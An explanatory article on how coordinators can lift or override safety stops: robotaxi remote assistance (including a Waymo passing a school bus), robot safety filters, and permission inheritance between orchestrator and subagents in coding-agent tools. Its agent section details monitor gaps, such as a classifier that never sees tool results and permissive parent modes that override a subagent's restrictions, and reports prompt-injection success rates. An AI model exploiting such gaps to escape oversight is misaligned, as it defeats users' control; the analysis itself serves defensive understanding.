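| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Checks its surroundings again before moving |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a risk |
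| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it slowly | Has to grant access before direct driving |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Uses or rejects the advice |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to act on it |

Tesla is the clearest exception to the rule that the human only advises. According to its letter, Tesla lets a remote worker take control as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane on a fast road. A worker can prompt the car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

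These letters describe what the companies intend, but all seven companies declined to disclose how often remote workers help their vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a few known mistakes come from thousands of answers or from millions.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is possible because workers respond to individual requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool instead of watching the cars continuously. Waymo adds that its cars resolve most requests themselves before a worker replies.

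Remote assistance comes under strain when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a spike of requests for confirmation that it was safe to cross at dead traffic lights. Some stood still for longer than usual, and residents photographed them blocking intersections, The Spokesman-Review reported. As an invented example, if 700 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 workers would need more than three minutes to clear the queue. The cars would be safe from most collisions while they waited, but they would block other traffic.

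### The school bus in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The first vehicle to stop for it was an empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

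The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo moved off and one after. Nobody was hurt.

The onboard system was right to stop and ask, but the coordinator mistakenly cleared it to proceed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' claim that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is justified, though the claim may hold for some kinds of advice.

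Waymo says that its cars reject a suggested path if it is unsafe under current conditions. Its letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into the path. The car could check that suggestion against its own sensor data. In Austin, the worker instead answered a question about what the car's sensors were detecting. The car had sent the question because its software was uncertain, so it had much less to check the answer against.

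The law requires drivers to wait because a child may step out from behind the bus too late for anyone to stop. A clear road ahead therefore did not make it safe to drive on, even though the car's collision avoidance could still have reacted to a child in the road.

The senator asks in the report whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The worker was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines, where staff hold local licences. Waymo says the typical delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account in March 2026, and did not explain why the worker answered "No".

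A car's own software, like a remote worker, can release the car too early. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on because of a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains the cause. The software included a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. In some cases, it then classified the car as blocking the bus it had stopped for, and moved the car out of the way.

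Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a bus. The conflict was between two rules inside the same car, so a company could have this problem even if it had no remote workers.

The update did not end the violations. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It does not report how many followed a remote worker's answer, so the Austin case shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

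### Who can lift a stop

The coordinators in these systems have very different powers over a vehicle that has stopped, or would stop, for its own reasons:

| System | What the coordinator normally does | Can it lift an onboard stop? | What the vehicle still checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresner and Stone's intersection | Grants or refuses a reservation | Yes, in advance: a car with a reservation ignores crossing traffic | Whether it can keep its reservation; other vehicles only after an emergency signal |
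| Warehouse fleet | Assigns routes and tasks | No: the area must be clear, and some stops also need a reset | People and objects in the scanner's area |
| Remote assistance | Answers questions and suggests paths | Sometimes: an answer can remove the reason for the stop | Obstacles and moving traffic, but not always what a signal means |

The warehouse arrangement is the safest of these against a mistaken coordinator, and it is practical because stopping a robot mostly just causes delay. The intersection design omits that protection to increase capacity. Its worst results came when the manager did not react to the crash and the cars had no independent trigger for braking.

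Remote assistance is harder to classify because "advice" covers inputs with very different effects. A suggested path gives the car another option, which it can reject. An answer such as "No, the signals are not active" changes the information the car's safety logic relies on, so the answer can work as an order to go. If the answer is wrong, the logic may work as designed and still reach a dangerous decision.

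In Austin, a remote worker's mistaken "no" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, while a mistaken "yes" would have kept the car waiting until the bus left. It would therefore make sense for a car to accept "yes" from one worker, but to require a second opinion before accepting "no", or to wait until it has seen the stop arms fold away. This would make some cars wait unnecessarily and take more of the remote workers' time.

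A rule that nobody may lift a stop remotely would go too far for a public road, because a remote worker can have good reason to end one, as in a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo struck a child near a school, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

A stopped car can put other people in danger too. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance during the response to a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to move it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and almost another minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which is a long delay for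 an ambulance.

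## Safety filters that correct an instruction as little as possible

The certified scanner on a warehouse truck can only stop the truck, even when slowing down a little would be enough. A safety filter is software that makes smaller corrections, passing on safe instructions unchanged and turning unsafe ones into safe ones. Of the two main kinds, one switches to a backup controller just before it is too late to recover, and the other adjusts commands as they arrive.

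### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the switching design, called Simplex, to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers had found a way to improve the product's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last attempt to change the control program had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars. Running the program on several computers and following the majority would not have helped. The old version would outvote the new one if engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, and if they upgraded a majority, the new version would control the process even if it was faulty.

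Simplex instead pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs the system as long as the simple one could still rescue it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying the aircraft, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

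Sha also counts people among the components that nobody can verify, such as a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. A coordinator fits into the design as another such component. The onboard safety logic only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the robot safe after it carries out an order, not whether the order is wise.

A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and its simple controller brakes at 1 m/s². If the robot is moving toward the wall at 1.5 m/s, it needs 1.125 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable only if it is at least 2.125 metres away. At 2 metres it is still within the limit but can no longer stop in time.

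*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the exact switching condition. The simple controller must take over if the proposed command could make the system unsafe during the next control period, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period. A system that starts in a recoverable state and obeys this condition stays safe. If the robot checks ten times a second, it covers 0.15 metres between checks, so the simple controller has to take over if the wall is less than 2.275 metres away at any check.

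Switching back needs a stricter test, or control could flip at every check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot in a group its own Simplex. λ is the most safety margin that any command could use up in one control period. The simple controller takes over when the margin falls below λ and hands back control only when the margin exceeds mλ, where m is greater than 1. If λ is 0.3 metres and m is 4, it takes over below 0.3 metres and hands back control above 1.2 metres. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time instead, so the simple controller has time to stabilise the system.

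Mehmood and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 robots for 50 seconds. The robots ran on their backup controllers for an average of 2.47 percent of the time, and no two came closer than the minimum distance. Without the backups, robots in the same flock came too close several times, and the flock took about 40 seconds to settle instead of 18. Each setup was run only once, so the 2.47 percent may not carry over to other groups.

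Most ground robots can use braking as the backup. For aircraft, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground with a fixed sequence of rolling and then pulling up.

### Limiting speed by the remaining margin

Simplex replaces the whole command. Filters based on a control barrier function change only the unsafe part. The function, h, measures the safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Every command must satisfy:

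dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may therefore shrink, but no faster than α times what is left of it. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may shrink, and a robot that starts with a positive margin never uses it up. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the order u₀, in the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives:

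u* = the permitted u with the smallest ‖u − u₀‖²

Suppose a robot is 3 metres from an obstacle and must stay at least 1 metre away, so h is 2 metres. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 metre per second. The filter leaves a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second unchanged and reduces one of 1.5 to 1.0. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second when the robot is 2 metres from the obstacle, and to 0.1 at 1.2 metres.

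The filter does not change sideways movement. If the coordinator orders the robot to move towards the obstacle at 1.2 metres per second and sideways at 0.9, the robot moves at 1.0 and 0.9. The filter can find the smallest correction only because it can measure how far apart two speeds are. An order to delete a file has no obvious nearest safe version, so call-time checks in agent software tend to either allow the order or refuse it.

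The designer's choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α at 0.5, the filter starts to reduce an order of 1.5 metres per second when the obstacle is 4 metres away, and the robot has to slow at 0.75 m/s². With α at 2, it starts at 1.75 metres, but the robot then has to slow at 3 m/s², and one with weak brakes would overrun the limit. For robots that cannot change speed instantly, engineers use an extended version of the condition that accounts for the robot's current speed.

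Barrier filters are less disruptive than Simplex, but they have drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions chattering, in which the corrections switch rapidly back and forth, and recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power. Simplex depends on how well its designers know the recoverable region, and if they underestimate it, the backup takes over unnecessarily.

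### Two robots that stop for each other

Suppose robots A and B are 3 metres apart and driving straight at each other. Each has orders to travel at 1.5 metres per second to a point behind the other, and they must stay at least 1 metre apart. With α at 0.5, the gap may close at no more than 1.0 metre per second. If the robots share this limit equally, each may drive towards the other at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

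| Seconds | Distance apart | Permitted closing speed | Speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 2 | 1.74 m | 0.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| 4 | 1.27 m | 0.14 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| 8 | 1.04 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

The robots do not collide, but they stop 1 metre apart and neither reaches its destination. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) prove in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that this always happens when two such robots and their destinations lie on one line, even if one robot pushes harder towards its destination than the other. They define a robot as deadlocked when its filter outputs zero speed while its ordinary controller still commands movement.

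The deadlock happens because the filter corrects the order as little as possible. Once the safety margin is gone, the permitted command closest to "drive straight ahead" is to stand still. Going round the other robot would be more useful, but it differs more from the order.

Exact alignment is rare in practice. Grover and colleagues found that a pair of wheeled robots deadlocked only if they started perfectly aligned. Sensor noise made this hard to arrange, so they had to assume a deadlock at the start to test their remedy. In the laboratory, however, three robots crossing from the corners of a triangle got stuck. The number of possible deadlock arrangements rises from one with two robots to four with three and 18 with four.

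A small random nudge may free the robots, but the filters can bring them back to the same position. Grover and colleagues instead have two deadlocked robots circle each other at the minimum distance until they swap places, then drive on. They prove that the robots reach their destinations without getting stuck again. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives each robot an indicator of when to start such a manoeuvre.

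A tie-break fixed in advance can also work, as it does between two TCAS units. For example, the robot with the higher serial number could always move aside. A coordinator can make a better choice if it knows that A is empty and B is carrying an urgent load. It might order A to move 2 metres to the side. A's filter allows the move because it does not bring the robots closer, and B then has room to pass.

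### One filter for the group or several smaller ones

A coordinator could also run the filter itself, collecting every robot's proposed command and looking for the closest safe combination. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested this with agents that learn by trial and error. Their filter, called a shield, blocks unsafe moves on a grid and changes the moves of as few agents as possible.

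In one example, two agents share a corridor of six cells, with A in cell 3 and B in cell 4. If A stays and B tries to enter cell 3, the shield makes B stay too. If each tries to enter the other's cell, stopping both would change two moves, while sending A back to cell 2 changes only one and lets B advance. Minimizing the number of changed moves across the group can therefore avoid a standoff that two separate filters would produce, although A has to go backwards.

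The disadvantage of a central shield is that the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five possible moves each, two agents have 25 joint moves and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, so they also divided the space into regions, each with its own shield. An agent crossing a border needs one shield to let it leave and the other to let it in. If the second shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is, so the first shield must not have let another agent move into its cell.

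The table compares a learning method without a shield and with each type of shield, using averages from evaluation after training. Both types eliminated collisions.

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
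| SUNY | 0.30 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Agents took up to two more steps with regional shields than with the central one, partly because they had to wait at borders. In a different environment, four agents with regional shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in another. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reviews later designs, in which the shields of nearby agents merge and separate as the agents move.

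For robots that move continuously, a central barrier filter has to consider every pair of robots. Three robots form three pairs, but 20 form 190. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports computing times of 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for 20. The longer time is about a third of the paper's 50-millisecond control period, so computing time alone does not rule out a central filter for 20 robots. But every robot also has to send its position and proposed command in each period, and all of them lose their protection if the central computer fails.

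### When no command satisfies every constraint

Separate filters avoid that dependence, but they can leave a robot with no safe command. Suppose robot B is moving along a corridor with A close behind and C stopped ahead. B has to brake to avoid C and keep moving to avoid A. It can satisfy either constraint alone, but no command satisfies both.

A robot that could stop instantly would avoid this problem as long as it still had some margin, because standing still would satisfy its share of every constraint. Robots with momentum and limited motors may not have that option. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that the filter may then have a solution in only some of the system's possible states. The filter in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) falls back on a command that balances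 closeness to the order against a heavy penalty for breaking constraints, which is sensible but no longer carries the safety guarantee.

How the robots divide the duty makes a large difference. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, simulated 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. Each could accelerate only in the direction it was facing. These are the results for fleets with motors of different strengths:

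| Arrangement | Control steps with no permitted command | Runs that broke the minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| Shares weighted by capability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Optimised shares | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |
| Central filter | 5.6% | not reported |

With equal shares, the proportion of steps with no permitted command rose from 29 percent with six robots to 68 percent with 12, as the space became more crowded. Even the central filter sometimes found no solution, so some of the conflicts came from the situation itself rather than from dividing the work.

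In the optimised version, a coordinator calculates the shares and broadcasts only those. Each robot then filters its own command. In the head-on example, the two robots are allowed to approach each other at a combined 1.0 metre per second. If another robot is pressing B from behind, the coordinator could give B 0.7 metres per second and A 0.3.

Any division is safe if the shares add up to the whole, but the robots have to change shares together. If B receives its new share of 0.7 but A misses the message and keeps its old 0.5, they may approach each other at 1.2 metres per second instead of 1.0. A practical system would need a rule for lost messages, such as having both robots keep the old shares until each has confirmed the new ones.

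When no division works, the coordinator in this design sends the robots complete commands, chosen to keep the worst violation as small as possible. In the 24 runs where this happened, 10.7 percent of steps had no permitted command, compared with 17.3 percent when each robot relaxed its own constraints. The coordinator therefore gains authority when the separate filters fail, which makes sense because it has information about the whole conflict.

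Seeing the whole group also helps to find the cause of a conflict. In 52 conflicts, Sah and Keshavan's method identified a pair of robots whose constraint was responsible, and relaxing that constraint made a solution possible in 94 percent of cases. Relaxing the constraint on the closest pair, or one chosen by a similar rule of thumb, worked in only 4 to 6 percent.

These results come from simulation. They also leave out deadlock, so they do not show how many robots reached their destinations.

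### What happens when someone removes the filter

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to use a central filter only during training and then let the robots avoid each other on their own. This proved dangerous with ordinary training. The filter had corrected every bad command before it could cause a collision, so the robots never learned which commands were bad.

The researchers therefore trained the robots on the corrected commands and on the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions that the robots had never encountered. The table shows results without the filter. All the robots had trained in groups of three.

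| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning behind the filter | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Learning from corrected commands | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Corrected commands and artificial near-collisions | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

The collision figures are percentages of episodes, and the goal figures are percentages of robots. The three-robot scenes had four obstacles and the 16-robot scenes only two, so the goal figures are not directly comparable between group sizes. In the three-robot scenes, robots using the filter itself reached only about 95 percent of their goals, so most of the unfinished journeys resulted from avoiding collisions in a crowded space.

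In 1,800 episodes with one or three robots that sensed only their surroundings, the full method had no collisions, which is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 600. With 20 robots and random destinations, 3.3 percent of episodes had a collision. In 17 of 18 flights with small quadcopters, every drone reached its goal without contact, but a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions.

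Given the 98.3 percent figure, a clean service record does not show that a controller is safe if it has always run behind onboard safety logic. Engineers should test the controller in simulation without the filter before they remove or weaken that protection.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs for these filters assume that the system starts in a safe or recoverable state and that its measurements are accurate. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.2 metres, the robot in the first example stops 0.8 metres from the obstacle instead of 1 metre.

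The filter's model of the robot may also be wrong. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how such errors affect barrier functions. Gadipudi and colleagues give a bound on the effect. If the margin shrinks faster than the condition allows by at most ν, it never falls below −ν/α. For example, if the robot's wheels carry it forward 0.1 metres per second faster than the filter expects, it ends up at most 0.2 metres closer than the minimum distance. A designer could cover this error and the sensor error by adding 0.4 metres to the minimum distance, though the robot might then no longer fit through narrow gaps.

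A neighbour without a filter is harder to avoid. Mehmood and colleagues' proof holds only if every agent uses their system. In the head-on example, suppose B has no filter and keeps driving at 1.5 metres per second. A slows as its margin shrinks, but it starts to reverse only once B is too close, and then too slowly to avoid being hit. If A instead takes full responsibility for avoiding the collision, it has to start reversing at 0.5 metres per second when B is still 3 metres away. This protects A only if it has room behind it and can reverse fast enough as B comes closer.

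The safety software also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the simple controller or the switching software crashes, the system loses that protection. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time.

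Even a perfect filter protects only what h measures. If h measured only distance, the filter would have let the Waymo in Austin pass the school bus.

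## How agent frameworks divide permissions between orchestrator and subagent

Software checks also constrain AI agents that work on computers. For these agents, precedence is largely a matter of whether a subagent follows its own permission settings or those of the agent that gave it the task.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a website's settings page no longer saves changes and fix it. The agent runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text. The model cannot open or delete files itself, so it writes tool calls, which are structured requests such as "read this file" or "run this command". The surrounding software carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request.

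For a larger job, the model can act as an orchestrator. It might send one subagent to find faulty code and another to fix it. Each subagent starts with its own instructions and reports back when it finishes. Willison's *16th March 2026* (2026) lists seven coding tools that support subagents, including Claude Code and Codex.

The software handles each tool call before it takes effect, so it can refuse a call regardless of what the model has written. A subagent may also decline an order because of how its developers trained the model, but that refusal depends on the model's own tendencies rather than on an external control.

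### Claude Code: modes, tools and deny rules

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Its user chooses a permission mode for the main conversation:

- Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections.
- Plan mode lets the agent investigate and propose changes without editing the source files.
- The acceptEdits mode lets it edit, move and delete files in the working folder without asking.
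- Auto mode has a second model, the classifier, review actions in place of the user.
- The dontAsk mode refuses anything that would otherwise need the user's approval.
- The bypassPermissions mode runs nearly everything at once.

The file that defines a subagent can also name a mode. Under the rules that Anthropic documented in late November 2026, the main conversation's mode determines whether that choice has any effect:

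| Mode of the main conversation | Mode of a subagent whose file names a different one |
|---|---|
| bypassPermissions, acceptEdits or auto | The main conversation's mode |
| Plan | Plan, with an exception for members of agent teams |
| Manual or dontAsk | Usually its own, but never bypassPermissions |

A permissive parent therefore overrides a stricter setting in the subagent's file, while a Manual parent can have a subagent that edits files without asking. Both results conflict with the principle, proposed in a 2026 O'Reilly essay, that a subagent should always receive fewer permissions than its parent. According to the essay's author, almost no current tool enforces this by default. The author is developing a standard for such limits and so may have an interest in this claim, but the table supports it.

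A subagent's file can list the tools it may use or remove some from the set it inherits. These restrictions are firmer than modes because they hold whatever mode the parent is in. However, a subagent with no editing tool can still change or delete files if it can run shell commands.

A deny rule in the session's settings blocks particular commands for the main conversation and every subagent, even in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, written for developers who build their own agents on the same software, gives the order of checks that produces this result:

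1. The developer's own scripts, called hooks, run first and can block a call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
3. The permission mode applies, and bypassPermissions approves every call that gets this far.
4. Allow rules approve any call they match.
5. The developer's program decides the rest.

The framework checks the permission mode before the allow rules, so if a developer lists file reading as the only allowed tool and then selects bypassPermissions, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands. A similar-looking list in a subagent's file does restrict the subagent, because it sets which tools the subagent has.

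Hooks can also modify a call. Much like a robot's safety filter, a hook could turn a deletion into a move to a holding folder. But someone has to decide in advance what the safer version of each command is.

Documented rules can differ from what the software does. In June 2026, the security company PromptArmor tested subagents created by dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature. According to Anthropic's documentation, these subagents would always run in acceptEdits mode. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reports that they instead inherited the session's mode, even when that mode was bypassPermissions. An administrator who relied on the documentation would have given the subagents much more freedom than intended.

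### Before, during and after: the auto-mode classifier

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic says the mode's classifier checks a subagent's work at three points.

Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the orchestrator's task description and can block the task. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the orchestrator's. Explicit rules apply first. File edits in the working folder and read-only actions then normally go ahead without review, and most other actions go to the classifier. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's actions and report before the orchestrator reads the report.

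If the last review finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. By then the subagent has already acted, so the review mainly keeps the orchestrator from building on a bad result.

When Claude Code runs the classifier itself, it gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most tool calls, but not the results of those calls. A web page with hidden instructions might therefore mislead the subagent, but the classifier never receives the page. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload changes, the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent judges that it is time to upload. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban may be lost when the software condenses a long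 conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, it skips the blocked action and the agent keeps working.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the classifier in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

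A second test, by Trajectory Labs, measured whether instructions hidden in outside content could make an agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was 0.09 percent when Anthropic's latest models ran in bypassPermissions mode. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the classifier added.

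### Codex: a sandbox that children inherit

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two permission controls, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the sandbox and the approval policy. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits what commands can do. By default, they can write only to the project folder and can't access the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask to go beyond those limits.

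A user can therefore switch off approvals in two ways. Setting the approval policy to "never" stops the approval prompts but leaves the sandbox in place, while `--yolo` removes both.

In Codex, subagents inherit the parent's sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. A subagent's own file can set a stricter one, such as read-only. But when Codex starts a subagent, it also reapplies any choices the user has made for the parent during the session, including `--yolo`. Codex loads the subagent's file first and the parent's live choices second, so the parent's choices override the file's settings, according to HexDocs' *10 subagents*, a guide to a third-party toolkit for Codex.

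If a subagent needs approval in an interactive session, the user sees a request labeled with the name of the subagent's thread. If nobody can answer, the action fails and the orchestrator receives the error.

Codex's Auto-review feature can also send approval requests to a reviewing model. The model reviews only actions that already need approval, and if the review fails or times out, the action does not run. A command that deletes an ordinary folder inside the project stays within the default sandbox, so it would not go to Auto-review. Claude Code's classifier would normally review the same command, and its default rules block irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

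In the Trajectory Labs test, hidden instructions succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and in 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

These inheritance rules come from OpenAI's June 2026 documentation. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting, added that month, that lets Codex start subagents without an explicit request, still under the parent's sandbox. Crosley lists v0.172.0, from 24 November, as the latest stable version, so some details may have changed since June.

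### The Agents SDK: a chain with an unchecked middle

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a toolkit for building systems of agents. Developers add automatic checks, called guardrails, at the points they choose. The SDK has no single permission mode that passes from a parent agent to its child.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool checks run on whichever tools the developer has attached them to.

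Suppose a user asks a system of three agents to free disk space. A planner decides what to remove, a cleaner removes it, and a reporter tells the user what happened. The developer gave all three agents input and output checks but attached none to the deletion tool.

| Step | Which automatic check runs |
|---|---|
| The user's request reaches the planner | The planner's input check |
| The planner tells the cleaner to delete a folder | None |
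| The cleaner deletes it | None |
| The cleaner passes its result to the reporter | None |
| The reporter answers the user | The reporter's output check |

The request to free disk space and the reporter's answer that the system has freed 2 gigabytes are both harmless, so the checks can correctly pass both even if the cleaner deletes the only copy of the company's accounts. The cleaner's own input check does not run, because input checks run only for the first agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the effect.

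Even the first check can come too late, because developers may run it in parallel with the first agent to save time, and the agent can then start work before the check has finished. OpenAI recommends making the agent wait if starting it would be costly or risky.

Developers can also mark a tool as needing approval. The run then pauses before the tool acts, even if the call comes from an agent nested inside another agent. The program can save the paused run and continue it once someone approves or rejects the call. If the program approves every request automatically, the pause offers no protection.

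### Agent2Agent: a remote agent can say no

In these three systems, one user or developer controls both the orchestrator and the subagent. Agent2Agent (A2A), by contrast, is a protocol for handing tasks to an agent that someone else may run. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the remote agent is opaque to the orchestrator, which sees a description of the agent's skills, a task number and the task's current state, but not the agent's tools, model or plans.

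One possible task state is "rejected", which Google Cloud defines to mean that "the agent has decided to not perform the task". The remote agent can reject a task at the start or after work has begun. Rejection is final, and sending another message to the same task produces an error. The orchestrator can still open a new task or look for another agent.

The remote agent can also pause to ask for more information or proof of identity. The orchestrator can ask to cancel any unfinished task, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

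A2A thus lets a subagent report a veto in a form that a program can tell apart from a failure. The agent's owner still has to decide when the agent should veto, and the O'Reilly essay points out that the protocol does not establish whether the original user authorised the action.

### A read-only subagent receives an order to delete

Suppose a developer sets up a code-review subagent that they intend to be read-only. The orchestrator tells it to delete a folder called "old-reports" inside the project, and the user has switched approvals off for the orchestrator. This is realistic, since Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. The table assumes the subagent's model tries to obey.

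| Parent | What makes the subagent read-only | What happens to the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode | Plan mode in its file | The subagent deletes it, because the parent's mode applies |
| Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode | Tools for reading and searching only | It survives, because the subagent has no tool that can delete it |
| Claude Code in bypassPermissions mode | No editing tools, but access to the shell | The subagent deletes it, unless a deny rule or hook blocks the command |
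| Codex with `--yolo` | Read-only sandbox in its file | The subagent deletes it, because the parent's choice removes the sandbox |
| Codex with approvals set to "never" | Read-only sandbox in its file | It should survive, if the user has not also changed the sandbox during the session |
| Agents SDK program that approves every request | Tools for reading only | It survives |
| Agents SDK program that approves every request | An instruction not to change anything, although it has a deletion tool | The subagent deletes it, unless a tool check blocks the call |
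| Any orchestrator using A2A | The remote owner's controls | The parent's setting does not reach the remote agent, which can reject the task |

The dependable restrictions are those that leave the subagent unable to delete. The parent's settings override any subagent settings that only control when it must ask for permission.

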